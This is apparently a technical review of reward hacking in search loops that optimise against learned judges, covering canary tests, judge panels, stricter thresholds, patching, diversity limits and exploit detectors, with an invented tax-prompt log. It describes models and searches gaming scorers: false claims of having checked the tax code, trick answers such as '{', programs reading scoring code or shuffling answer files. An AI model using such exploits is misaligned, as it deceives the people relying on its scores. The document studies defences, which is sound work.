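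Distance measures how unusual an answer is, not whether it is wrong. A prompt that makes every answer ask for the tax year first could move all the answers far outside the ordinary range while improving them. An exploit already common in the starting population would add little distance, because the ordinary range would include it. The InfoRM results come from reinforcement learning, so a prompt or output search would need its own test of how well distance predicts lower quality.

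### Canary cases

A canary case is a test that no honest candidate can pass, so a pass is evidence of cheating or of a faulty scorer. Wahi took the name from computer security, where a canary token is a credential with no legitimate use. The first canary was the faulty contract case that had exposed the agents' copying. Its reference answer treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. In the later system, a perfect score on a suite with a canary triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result.

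A canary can detect cheating without anyone knowing in advance how the cheating works. It could also catch some exploits of a learned scorer. For example, if a judge compares answers to maths problems with reference answers, the loop could include canary problems whose references are deliberately false. An honest answer would fail these problems, but a judge that accepts "{" regardless of the reference would still accept it. If the judge accepts "{" 63% of the time, as one judge did on ordinary problems, five independent canaries have a 99% chance of catching the exploit at least once.

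Exploits that are added to an honest attempt can escape detection. The preamble of legal terms in Wahi's compliance suites raised the judge's acceptance rate to 80.0%, which would not have triggered the audit because it is not a perfect score. Wahi also warns that an exploit could be designed to fail the canary, though none was in the recorded runs.

A canary gives false alarms if honest candidates can pass it by guessing, as they would about half the time on a yes-or-no question. The optimiser should not receive canary failures, because it may treat them as mistakes and rewrite the prompt to produce the false answer.

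### A log of five rounds

The following log is invented. A search has 100 prompts for answering tax questions, of the same three kinds as in the earlier tax example, and fills each new round by tournaments of four with perfect inheritance. The judge gives ordinary prompts 60 and prompts that ask for the tax year 75, which match the percentages of their answers that are correct. It gives prompts that claim to have checked the tax code 85, although only 60% of their answers are correct. A control judge gives the three kinds 60, 72 and 68. In each round, accountants check 60 answers from randomly chosen prompts. A bias search has already added the claim to have checked the tax code to the list of features to count.

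| Round | Judge | Control judge | Accountants: correct | Prompts asking for tax year | Prompts with the claim | Effective lineages | Canaries passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 61 | 62% | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 66 | 64 | 60% | 33 | 4 | 38 | 0 |
| 3 | 74 | 69 | 72% | 69 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 73% | 52 | 48 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 84 | 68 | 62% | 7 | 93 | 1 | 0 |

In round 2, true accuracy, calculated from the mix of prompts, rises from 62% to 65%, but two measures give false alarms. The accountants' figure falls by 2 points, which is well within the audit's standard error of about 6 points. The number of effective lineages drops by more than half because a useful instruction is spreading.

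Round 3 is the best of the five, with a true accuracy of 70%. Both judges and the accountants show an improvement. Only 15 prompts contain the claim, but that number has almost quadrupled twice in a row.

In round 4, the judge's average rises by 6 points, the control judge's by about 1, and the accountants' figure by 1, but true accuracy has fallen to 68%. The control judge is closer to the truth than the main judge, but it also overrates the claim, so its score levels off when it should fall. Anyone who waited for a clear fall in the control score or the audit would continue to round 5.

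The feature counts are more informative. In round 3, the 15 prompts with the claim left 48 descendants, or 3.2 each, while the 69 that asked for the tax year left 52, or 0.75 each. In the audits from rounds 3 and 4, 24 of 38 answers from prompts with the claim were correct (63%), compared with 56 of 72 from prompts that asked for the tax year (78%). The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the claim shows no advantage in quality to match its advantage in survival.

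Deleting the claim and measuring again, as in the earlier example, would answer the question, and could have done so as early as round 2, when only four prompts contained the claim.

By round 5, the judge's score is at its highest and accuracy is back below where it started. The claim is in 93 prompts, but a rule that requires it to appear in a majority of prompts for three rounds in a row could not confirm a takeover until round 7. That rule works for measuring takeovers after the fact but is too slow for an alarm. The canaries never flag the takeover, because the claim does not help a prompt pass a test with a false reference answer.

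Auditing the highest-scoring prompt could have given the earliest warning, because that prompt already contained the claim in round 1. It scored 85, far above the population's average of 62, but checking 100 of its answers would have shown an accuracy of about 60%.

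## Can repairing the scorer prevent a takeover?

Correcting the scoring mistake that an exploit depends on should stop the exploit from spreading. In the tax search logged above, if the judge had given prompts with the false claim 60 rather than 85, the useful instruction would have spread instead. But another exploit can spread if even one flaw remains, and a scorer that rejects more exploits may also reject more good candidates.

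### Using several scorers

A loop can rate every candidate with several scorers and combine the ratings. Averaging the ratings dilutes one scorer's mistake. If the loop takes the minimum instead, a candidate scores well only when every scorer rates it highly. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average penalises candidates whose ratings vary between scorers.

The next table applies these rules to four judges in the tax example. One judge is harsh and gives a score of 65 instead of 75 to prompts that ask for the tax year.

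| Prompt | Judges' scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the tax year | 75, 75, 75, 65 | 72.5 | 65 | 68.2 |
| Claims to have checked, and one judge overrates it | 85, 60, 60, 60 | 66.3 | 60 | 55.4 |
| Claims to have checked, and three judges overrate it | 85, 85, 85, 60 | 78.8 | 60 | 67.9 |
| Claims to have checked, and all four overrate it | 85, 85, 85, 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

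If one judge overrates the claim, all three rules favour the better prompt. If three judges overrate it, the average favours the claim, but the rule that penalises disagreement still narrowly favours the better prompt. If all four overrate it, all three rules favour the claim. The minimum also depends heavily on the harshest judge. If that judge gave the better prompt 55, the minimum would favour the claim even when only one judge overrated it.

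The benefit of a panel depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose four judges each accept an exploit on 30% of questions, and an answer passes only if all four accept it. If their mistakes are independent, the exploit passes on 0.8% of questions (0.3⁴). If all four accept it on the same questions, it still passes on 30%. Requiring all four to agree also rejects more good answers. If each judge independently accepts 90% of good answers, only 66% pass.

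For averages, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If J judges have errors with the same variance, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the panel's average is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine judges was 0.391, so the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item.

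Disagreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share. Four scores of 85 could mean that a prompt deserves 85, or that it deserves 60 and every judge overrates it by 25. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot distinguish these cases without further assumptions. An independent check can, but its random noise looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. They propose using two checks whose errors are unrelated, but this is hard to arrange with learned scorers. When they used two learned scorers from different model families as checks, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one scorer must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

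### Panels under optimisation

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a search optimises against a panel of scorers, which correlations on a fixed benchmark do not show. Each panel had five reward models. In some panels, the models shared their pretraining (initial training on general text) and differed only in the random seed for their later training as scorers. In others, each model was pretrained separately.

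They used best-of-n to select summaries, and a larger reward model compared the results with ordinary summaries. It rated the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single model had made the selection, 87.3% when a group of models with the same pretraining had made it, and 90% when the group's models had been pretrained separately. Averaging the group's scores was usually the best way to combine them or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The larger model had been trained on the same preference data as the groups, so it may have missed some exploits. A separate language-model judge also rated the groups above single models, but its ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

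Some exploits got high scores from every reward model in a group. When an assistant was trained against a group, about half of its answers were lists, which is on the edge of a majority takeover. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, among both those people preferred and those they rejected. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for general quality, and lost many of their numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are far from their training data. Their scores then agree, so a penalty for disagreement has little effect.

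Later designs reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including one model with many output layers and a single model made by averaging the weights of several models. Separate pretraining helped most in the 2023 experiments, so designs that share most of a model probably lose some of the protection.

Afrin and Shihab's own experiment is more recent but small. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and panels of up to five judges selected the best. The five-judge average overstated the quality of its choices much less than single judges did, but its choices were only slightly better. They were correct on 10.0% of problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single judges, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct on 36.7% of problems. No other way of combining the scores, including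 taking the minimum or penalising uncertainty, was clearly better than the plain average. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, and stronger generators may give different results.

### Conservative scoring

A conservative scorer gives a low rating when it is uncertain. A panel of judges can do this by using the lowest score or by penalising disagreement. A single judge can instead output the probability that an answer is correct, and the loop can accept only answers whose probability is above a high threshold.

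This works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 98% of the answers rated 98% likely to be correct are correct. But a search can destroy calibration without any change to the scorer. Suppose a judge rates 1,000 ordinary answers 98% likely to be correct, and 980 of them are. One of the 20 wrong answers contains an exploit, and the search copies it until 90% of the answers with this rating contain it. If 98% of the rest are still correct, only about 10% of all answers with the rating are correct. The judge would still pass the original calibration test on ordinary answers.

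Afrin and Shihab's guarantee for adaptive search assumes that this problem doesn't occur. It requires the judges' average error to stay centred on zero and within the same limits at every step, whatever the search has already tried, and a loop that has begun to copy an exploit violates that condition.

They also derived a guarantee that uses measured errors and applies to candidates drawn from a fixed distribution. On maths problems with known answers, 80 pairs of test answers gave a bound too loose to exclude anything. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs. Even then, a loop that rewrites its candidates would change the distribution and, as with HedgeTune, soon need a new bound.

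### What a stricter judge rejects

Judges often err by accepting outputs they should reject. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), these false acceptances made up at least 70% of judges' errors in 14 of 20 experimental conditions. Raising the acceptance threshold therefore looks like an easy repair.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured the drawbacks such a threshold can have. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. At its normal threshold, the judge accepted many wrong answers, and the model never learned to abstain. The model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key. The researchers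 therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers.

In the next table, a true reward of 100 means every answer to the new questions was correct. Answering "I don't know" to every question would score 50. The last column covers questions about former states, such as Yugoslavia, whose capitals the model could already name before training.

| Source of the reward | True reward | Known former capitals refused |
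|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Qwen judge, normal threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 69.0 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 84.2 | 0% |
| The untrained model's own majority answer | 82.9 | 11% |

Only twelve of the model's correct training answers concerned former capitals, and the strictest judge rejected eleven of them. It rated "Rome" as 96% likely to be correct for the Roman Republic, but its threshold for accepting an answer was by then above 98%. To test whether these few verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. The model refused 31% of questions about former capitals when Yue and Vance rejected none of the twelve answers, 85% when they rejected four and 97% when they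 rejected all twelve.

In this case the repair caused "I don't know" to take over within one kind of question, because the judge underrated correct answers, not because it overrated refusals. The loss did not show in the overall figures. Models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answers, compared with 26.6 for models that abstained equally often after training with random rejections.

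Taking a majority vote of five judges did not help. At the same strictness, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and training removed 85% of the former capitals in one case and 95% in another. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

The last two rows of the table show ways to avoid most of the loss. One is to use a much stronger judge. The other is to sample answers from the model before training, then reward it for giving the answer most samples agreed on, and for abstaining when they disagreed. This method needs no judge, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the samples share, and it suits short factual answers better than essays or prompts.

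### Rewriting or replacing the judge

Developers can also rewrite the judge's instructions, which costs far less than training a new judge. Wahi tried this in six rounds on the suite of 54 software directories described earlier. Exact agreement is the share of directories where the judge's rating matched the reference rating. Average error is in points on the five-point scale.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
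|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to discourage leniency | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for memory leaks | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for subscriptions left open | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

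Rounds 2 to 5 targeted actual mistakes by the judge. It had scored one service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although a memory leak would eventually crash the service and a human expert gave it 1. In another program, the judge had described code as defensive when it silently discarded every error. The judge had identified this code but misjudged its effect, so an instruction to look more carefully would not have been enough.

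In round 6, the rubric stayed the same, but the judge had to write its rationale before its score. A language model writes one word after another, so a rationale written after the score can only justify it. Wahi concludes that constraints on a judge's output work better than advice about what to value.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. In a single run, round 6 matched the reference on five more directories than round 5 and three more than the original rubric. Even if no directory got worse after round 5, a sign test on five improvements would give a p-value of 0.06. The reordered judge still disagreed with the reference on nearly half of the directories.

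The judge's agreement had been much higher, at 80%, on the small subset used for tuning. Wahi says in one passage that this subset had 15 directories and in another that it had 10. If it was the 15 directories that human experts had rated, the judge matched the ratings for 12 of those but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of this gap is probably overfitting. But a model had rated the other 39, so the judge may also have disagreed with that model where it would have agreed with a human.

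Testing a judge with known exploits is more informative than measuring its agreement on ordinary cases. In Lyu and colleagues' maths experiments, xVerify-0.5B-I, a judge with only about half a billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 trick answers on at most 0.4% of problems. A trick that made up 4% of the answers would therefore have had an exposure of at most 0.04, far below the lowest level at which exploitation began in the main runs. On hard problems, none of the three runs with this judge led to exploitation, whereas all three with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B did.

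Replacing a scorer can therefore prevent a takeover, at least by known exploits and for the length of those runs. A judge's size is a poor predictor of whether it will work as a replacement.

### Retraining and patching

Once a search has found an exploit, developers can add low-rated examples of it to the scorer's training data or write a rule that rejects it. If the scorer has other flaws, the search can then exploit those instead. In the maths experiments, masking one loophole sometimes delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

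Suppose a judge has four flaws with exposures of 6, 5, 3 and 0.5. By the rule given earlier (280 divided by the exposure), exploitation would become detectable at about step 47. Fixing the largest flaw would delay this to step 56, and fixing the next would delay it to step 93. With only the smallest flaw left, exploitation would not become detectable until about step 560, so a run of 300 steps would probably end first. Repeated repair can therefore prevent a takeover in a run of limited length, if few flaws have high exposure and the repairs don't create new ones.

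Patches often cover too few of the ways to exploit a scorer. If a model has 20 equally common ways of claiming to have checked the tax code, and the judge overrates them all equally, a rule against one phrase removes only 5% of the total overrating. Training the judge to ignore unsupported claims of checking would cover all 20. Tests of the repair also need to include different wordings, because in Lyu and colleagues' audit, a judge's acceptance rate for one string differed from the average for its family of tricks by up to 67 percentage points.

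Some scorer errors don't need to be repaired. Yue and Vance built a grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised which ones were rewarded. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, the rate expected by chance. By contrast, training against a grader that rewarded length led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In a search for a reusable prompt, it is therefore most important to repair errors tied to the form of an answer or to a whole class of questions, but in a search for one best output, an isolated error can matter just as much.

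Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied a longer patch cycle. They trained models to do well in simulated systems of rules, where a language model worked out the result of each proposed strategy. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a patch to the rules. In five simulations that ran for 100 iterations, the best scores mostly came early, but the models kept finding loopholes until the end. Many patches ruled out the visible wording of a strategy but left the underlying mechanism intact. Liu and colleagues conclude that the cycle does not stabilise.

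Their setup favoured that outcome. The patches changed the rules but not the simulator that produced the scores, and the reward gave extra credit for beating the previous best score. Five simulations also cannot show that the cycle would never end. The researchers say their negative results for defences should be read narrowly. When strategies faced a shared and growing set of patches, many of those from an evolutionary prompt search failed quickly, while those from reinforcement learning lasted longer. Patching may therefore work better in prompt search than in training, although the evolutionary strategies were also less realistic from the start.

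Asking the model to find its own exploits does not reliably speed up the cycle. In the same study, when asked to criticise the loopholes they had discovered, the models flagged only 37% of them.

Retraining a scorer on new candidates has a mixed record. Retraining on fooling images, as described earlier, helped a photograph classifier far more than digit classifiers, but it also led to many recognisable pictures being rejected. WebRL, a method for training agents that use websites, trains its reward model on the agent's recent attempts so that the scorer learns from the kind of behaviour it has to rate. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, says this reduces the mismatch between the scorer and the agent's behaviour, but calls robustness under sustained optimisation an open challenge.

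The timing of a repair also matters. In round 5 of the tax log, 93 prompts contained the false claim and seven still asked for the tax year. If developers corrected the judge then, this useful instruction would spread to about 25, 69 and 99 prompts over the next three rounds. If they waited one more round, the instruction would almost certainly be gone, and the corrected judge would have no better prompts to select until a rewrite happened to restore it. Saving the population from each round avoids this, because developers can then restart the loop from round 3, when 69 prompts still had the instruction, using the corrected judge.

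## Which limits on the search prevent a takeover?

Developers can also leave a flawed scorer as it is and restrict the search. They can weaken selection, divide the population so that each candidate competes with only some of the others, or reject certain candidates whatever their scores. In the simple model used earlier, a rare artifact spreads if its growth factor hk, the inheritance rate multiplied by the tournament size, is greater than 1. A limit that reduces hk but doesn't bring it below 1 delays the takeover without preventing it.

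### Weaker selection and fewer rounds

Tournaments of two, the smallest size that selects at all, prevent a takeover only if rewriting removes the artifact more than half the time. For an artifact that survives 90% of rewrites (h = 0.9), cutting the tournament size k from 4 to 2 halves the growth factor from 3.6 to 1.8. An artifact that starts at 1% of the population then reaches a majority in round 8 instead of round 4, and settles at 89% instead of 90%.

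A loop can soften selection further by sometimes letting the lower-scoring candidate win. If the higher-scoring of two candidates wins with probability c, an artifact with inheritance rate h has a growth factor of 2ch. Blocking an artifact with h = 0.9 requires c below 0.56, which is close to choosing parents at random. That limit would also stop a useful instruction with the same inheritance rate from spreading.

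Softer selection may even eliminate the useful instruction before the false claim. In the earlier tax example, the claim raises a prompt's score from 60 to 85, while the instruction to ask for the tax year raises it to 75. If each prompt's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, then while both additions are rare, the claim's frequency is multiplied by 1.42h each round and the instruction's by 1.25h. With h = 0.75, the claim becomes about 6% more common per round and the instruction about 6% less common.

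Limiting the number of rounds can end the run before most candidates contain an exploit, but if the loop returns its highest-scoring candidate, one candidate with the exploit is enough to compromise the result. Suppose each round produces 20 candidates and each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing the exploit. The exploit then appears at least once within five rounds in 63% of runs.

Running fewer rounds may at least sacrifice little performance. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) compared evolutionary search with independent sampling by the number of tokens used, and audited the results for exploits. Evolutionary search was better by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on a geometry problem about placing points, it was better by 23% to 28%. Independent samples cannot inherit an exploit, but picking the best of them can still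 select one. On one task, choosing the top program without a filter would have returned a degenerate program with either search method.

### When to stop

Wahi's production loop stops when the pass rate on the training cases has not improved for three rounds. This rule saves money but does not protect against an exploit, because an exploit raises the pass rate and so keeps the loop running. Wahi warns in *Optimizing the Score* that quality can start to fall before the score levels off, and recommends basing the decision to stop on evidence that the optimiser cannot influence.

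In the invented log of the tax search, the judge's score was still rising in round 5, but a rule that stopped the run once the accountants' figure was 10 points below its best would have ended it in that round. The developers could then have gone back to the population saved in round 4, when true accuracy was 68% instead of 61%. A rule that stopped the run at any fall would have ended it in round 2 because of noise.

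Even if the search stops in time, the prompt with the highest judge score may contain the false claim. In round 4, 48 of the 100 prompts contained it, and the judge scored all of them above the rest. The independent check is therefore needed to choose the final prompt as well as the round.

### Limits on how far a prompt can change

In reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence limits how far the distribution of outputs can move. Prompt searches often limit the number of edits instead. Wahi's system rejects a change with more than two edits to the instructions or more than one new example, but it allows five edits when two existing rules conflict.

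A limit on the number of edits per round does not limit how much behaviour can change. One edit can replace a long passage, and two edits per round add up to 100 over fifty rounds. A short edit can also have a large effect. In one of Wahi's suites, agents without file access kept trying to open a reference file, and four cases timed out. Adding a sentence below the original instruction that told agents not to open the file fixed two of the cases. Putting nearly the same text at the top of the section, and stating that it took priority, fixed all four. In another suite, a change that passed every check on its text cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

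The earlier bound on the gap between score and quality uses KL divergence, so it does not apply to a count of edits. Wahi suggests measuring changes in behaviour on a separate set of questions. This measures the right thing, but limiting those changes would also reject useful ones with large effects. A limit on edits also helps preserve an exploit once the loop has accepted it.

### Niches, islands and archives

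A niche is a part of the population whose members compete only with one another. Niches can confine an exploit that works on only one kind of candidate. For example, if a judge overrates legal jargon only in formal answers, the exploit could take over the formal answers in an archive sorted by tone, while good informal answers survive. If the judge instead overrates the claim to have checked the tax code, that exploit could win every niche, because the claim fits an answer in any tone.

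An archive can preserve an exploit that would die out in an ordinary population. Suppose an archive has 100 places and one holds a carrier. Each step rewrites a randomly chosen candidate and puts the new version in a random place if it outscores the candidate there. If carriers outscore all other candidates in every place, an exploit with h = 0.9 reaches a majority after about 580 rewrites on average, and one with h = 0.2 after about 2,600. The exploit with h = 0.2 disappears under tournaments of four, because each round replaces the whole population. The archive replaces a candidate only with a higher-scoring one, so it never loses the exploit, which spreads at any inheritance rate above zero.

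This calculation assumes that rewrites move freely between niches. If only one rewrite in ten produces a candidate in a different niche, the takeover takes about ten times as long. If none does, the exploit stays in its original niche.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a search by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues for prompts that cause a language model to answer unsafely. They used MAP-Elites, and the learned scorer was a reward model that rated how unsafe the answers were. The search found prompts that led the reward model to rate safe answers as unsafe, and these ineffective prompts filled the archive. The researchers then switched to a judge that compared answers with one another, which resisted the exploit better. Samvelyan gives no figures for either judge.

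The island model keeps several separate populations and occasionally copies candidates between them. Ishibashi and colleagues arranged five islands in a ring and, after every 50 programs, copied the top 10% of each island's programs to its neighbours. An exploit that ranks first is therefore among the first to migrate. If copies travel both ways around the ring, it can reach all five islands in two migrations.

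Without migration, an exploit has to arise separately on each island. If it would take over an isolated population 20% of the time, it takes over at least one of five islands 67% of the time, but all five only 0.03% of the time. Isolation therefore preserves good alternatives, but choosing the highest-scoring candidate across all islands still returns the exploit. Choosing between the islands' winners requires an independent check.

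To increase diversity in their search for memory-saving programs, Poudel and colleagues used nine to twelve islands, varied the rewriting model's randomness and, in one run, used a population of 600. The two runs described earlier, in which an exploit won, had nine and twelve islands.

None of these reports gives the exploit's share of the population. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* comes closer, although its scorers were hand-coded. In its worst run on a transaction-scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had that exploit's score. That is less than a majority, but a loop that picked parents only from the top of the pool would have picked only programs using this exploit.

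### The cost of diversity

Forcing the population to stay varied may slow real improvement. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 72,000 candidates from searches with 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning and prompt optimisation. It measured a candidate's novelty by its distance from the nearest earlier one. Novelty did not predict how good a search's final result was. Successful searches made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on candidates with similar meanings or behaviour. Novel candidates helped only when the population was already fairly concentrated.

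This supports the earlier warning that falling diversity is weak evidence of a takeover. But Zhang and colleagues counted any rise in the best score as an improvement and did not look for exploits. In the prompt tasks, the score measured how much the model's words overlapped with reference texts, so a higher score did not guarantee better writing.

Rewarding diversity directly gives the model another score to exploit. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with separate rewards for correct maths answers and diversity. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text. When the researchers reduced the diversity reward for text unrelated to the question, the model added random, superficially related text instead. The problem did not occur with a reward model that rated the entire response.

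*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the diversity reward only to responses whose quality score passes a threshold, and penalises certain problems of length, language and format. This guards against worthless variety, but the quality score comes from a reward model, so a response that the model overrates still passes.

### Rewriting as a filter

A loop can also use rewriting to remove artifacts before selection spreads them. In the simple model, rewriting blocks an exploit but not an improvement if the exploit's inheritance rate is below 1/k and the improvement's is above it. Suppose k = 4 and a language model restates every prompt in its own words. If this removes a meaningless string of punctuation 90% of the time but a useful instruction only 10% of the time, their growth factors are 0.4 and 3.6. The false claim to have checked the tax code is an ordinary sentence, so rewriting would probably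 keep it as often as the useful instruction.

Simple code works better for some surface features. If a program collapsed repeated spaces before scoring, the reward model that favoured extra spaces could no longer reward them. But it would also damage poetry or computer code that depends on spacing.

Restating a prompt can also remove its good features, and the risk is greater when they work only in combination. If each of ten useful instructions survives 90% of the time, all ten survive only 35% of the time. With k = 4, the complete set has a growth factor of 1.4, compared with 3.6 for a one-sentence exploit that survives 90% of the time.

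Wahi uses a narrower filter on the examples the optimiser adds to a prompt. Each example must replace names and dates with placeholders, recreate the pattern of a case without copying it, and state the general principle. The model that reviews changes rejects any added text that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a training case. These rules target memorised cases but would not remove phrases the judge overrates.

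Wahi also found that a ban on all specific numbers would have removed legitimate contract rules. A rule with a particular time limit might come from a published standard, or the optimiser might have inferred it from three failed test cases. The wording can be identical in both cases, so a filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish them.

There seem to be no published tests of rewriting as a filter against exploits. Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence of a drawback, finding that searches tended to end with worse scores when rewrites changed candidates more. The association disappeared once they accounted for how often rewrites improved on the candidates they came from, which suggests that large changes worsen final scores mainly by making improvements less frequent.

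### Checks that outrank the reviewer

In Wahi's production system, the models that diagnose failures, draft edits and review them have no tools, start afresh each round and see only training cases, so none of them can apply an edit. Each edit goes through three stages:

1. **Mechanical checks.** Code rejects edits that exceed the limits, tell the agent to read files or run commands, or break the prompt's required format.
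2. **Model review.** A language model judges whether the edit is general, concise and possible to follow. Its approval cannot override a mechanical rejection.
3. **Re-evaluation.** The coordinating agent applies the edit and reruns the training cases. It undoes the edit if the pass rate falls and further attempts to repair it fail.

In about fifty rounds across ten suites, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals:

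| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary case | 1 |

The six reversals show why re-evaluation is necessary, because those edits had already passed the mechanical checks and the model review. They don't show that re-evaluation protects against exploits, because an exploit raises the pass rate. The two rejections for too many examples happened because the drafting model's instructions allowed three examples while the mechanical check allowed one. That leaves at most five cases in which the checks stopped possible cheating or a broken measurement.

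The preamble of legal terms described earlier could still pass the first and third stages, because it needed only a small edit, kept the required format and improved the training score. The model reviewer, which is itself a learned scorer, would have to stop it. The drafting model can revise a rejected edit up to three times and has access to the reviewer's earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that an edit accepted on the third attempt may therefore suit the reviewer better without being a better edit.

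The extra checks add little computation. In one round on the largest suite, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases used about 45 million.

### Barring flagged candidates from becoming parents

In Vesper, Ishibashi and colleagues' program-writing system, a separate language-model agent reads each new program after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring code. A program that the agent flags as an exploit cannot become a parent.

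If the agent flags a share d of carriers, the growth factor falls from hk to hk(1 − d). With h = 0.9, the agent must flag more than 72% of carriers to block the exploit when k = 4, or more than 44% when k = 2. An imperfect detector can therefore prevent a takeover if it can catch each descendant independently of whether it caught the parent. But if it cannot detect a particular trick, it will probably miss most of the programs that inherit it.

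The next table gives Vesper's results on the circle-packing problem. Each row covers two runs with a budget of 40 million tokens each, and the number of programs is an average. A valid solution cannot score above 3, so the researchers removed higher scores before reporting the best valid score.

| Model writing the programs | Detection | Programs | Flagged | Highest recorded score | Best valid score |
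|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | 452 | – | over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

Detection prevented the stronger model's search from returning a worthless program, but the best valid score was the same with and without detection. Ishibashi and colleagues nevertheless say that detection improved the stronger model's results. When the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts, the detector flagged 16.6% of programs, and the best valid score was slightly lower with detection (2.63110) than without it (2.63599).

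Detection also used part of the token budget, so the stronger model wrote about a quarter fewer programs. The paper shows that exploits arose often, but it does not give their share in the runs without detection or the detector's error rate, so it does not measure how much the detector reduced their spread.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) uses a similar check in reinforcement learning. Some of its models learned to shuffle a sample answer file and submit it as their solution, so the researchers had the language model o3-mini inspect the code before it ran and gave flagged code a reward of −0.5. Training with this penalty also rewards exploits that o3-mini does not recognise.

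A ceiling on scores is an easier filter to apply. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), some programs for a cloud-scheduling task found the scoring function and used it to choose among possible answers. Genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015 after the search. A ceiling works only if exploits score far above genuine solutions. It would catch a circle-packing score of 10¹⁰, but on another version of the scheduling task, removing an exploit lowered the top result only from 1.08 to 1.05. A filter that runs after the search also doesn't stop exploits from becoming parents.

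### Checking the set-up before a run

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier check in AlphaEvolve, the program-writing system from the search for Gemini probes. Before a run, a language model called the critique agent reads the problem description, the starting program and the scoring code, and looks for weaknesses that have led to exploits in the past. The user can also run a short test and inspect the results before starting the full search.

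Eleven mathematicians used this version of AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. Bäuerle and colleagues say the critique caught common problems in advance, but they do not report how many. Exploits still often emerged during runs. For example, one program defined a new type of list whose "length" meant something different. Users typically stopped such a run, closed the loophole and started again. Bäuerle and colleagues describe the evidence for their diagnostic tools as limited.

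### How a holdout wears out

A frozen holdout is a set of cases that the loop reserves at the start, like the 19 in Wahi's largest suite. The pass rate rose almost as much on those cases as on the training cases, which suggests that the improvement carried over to new cases. However, rerunning a suite could change the result by one case, which is half of the held-out gain. None of the checks rejected anything in that run, so the run provides no evidence about whether they can prevent a takeover.

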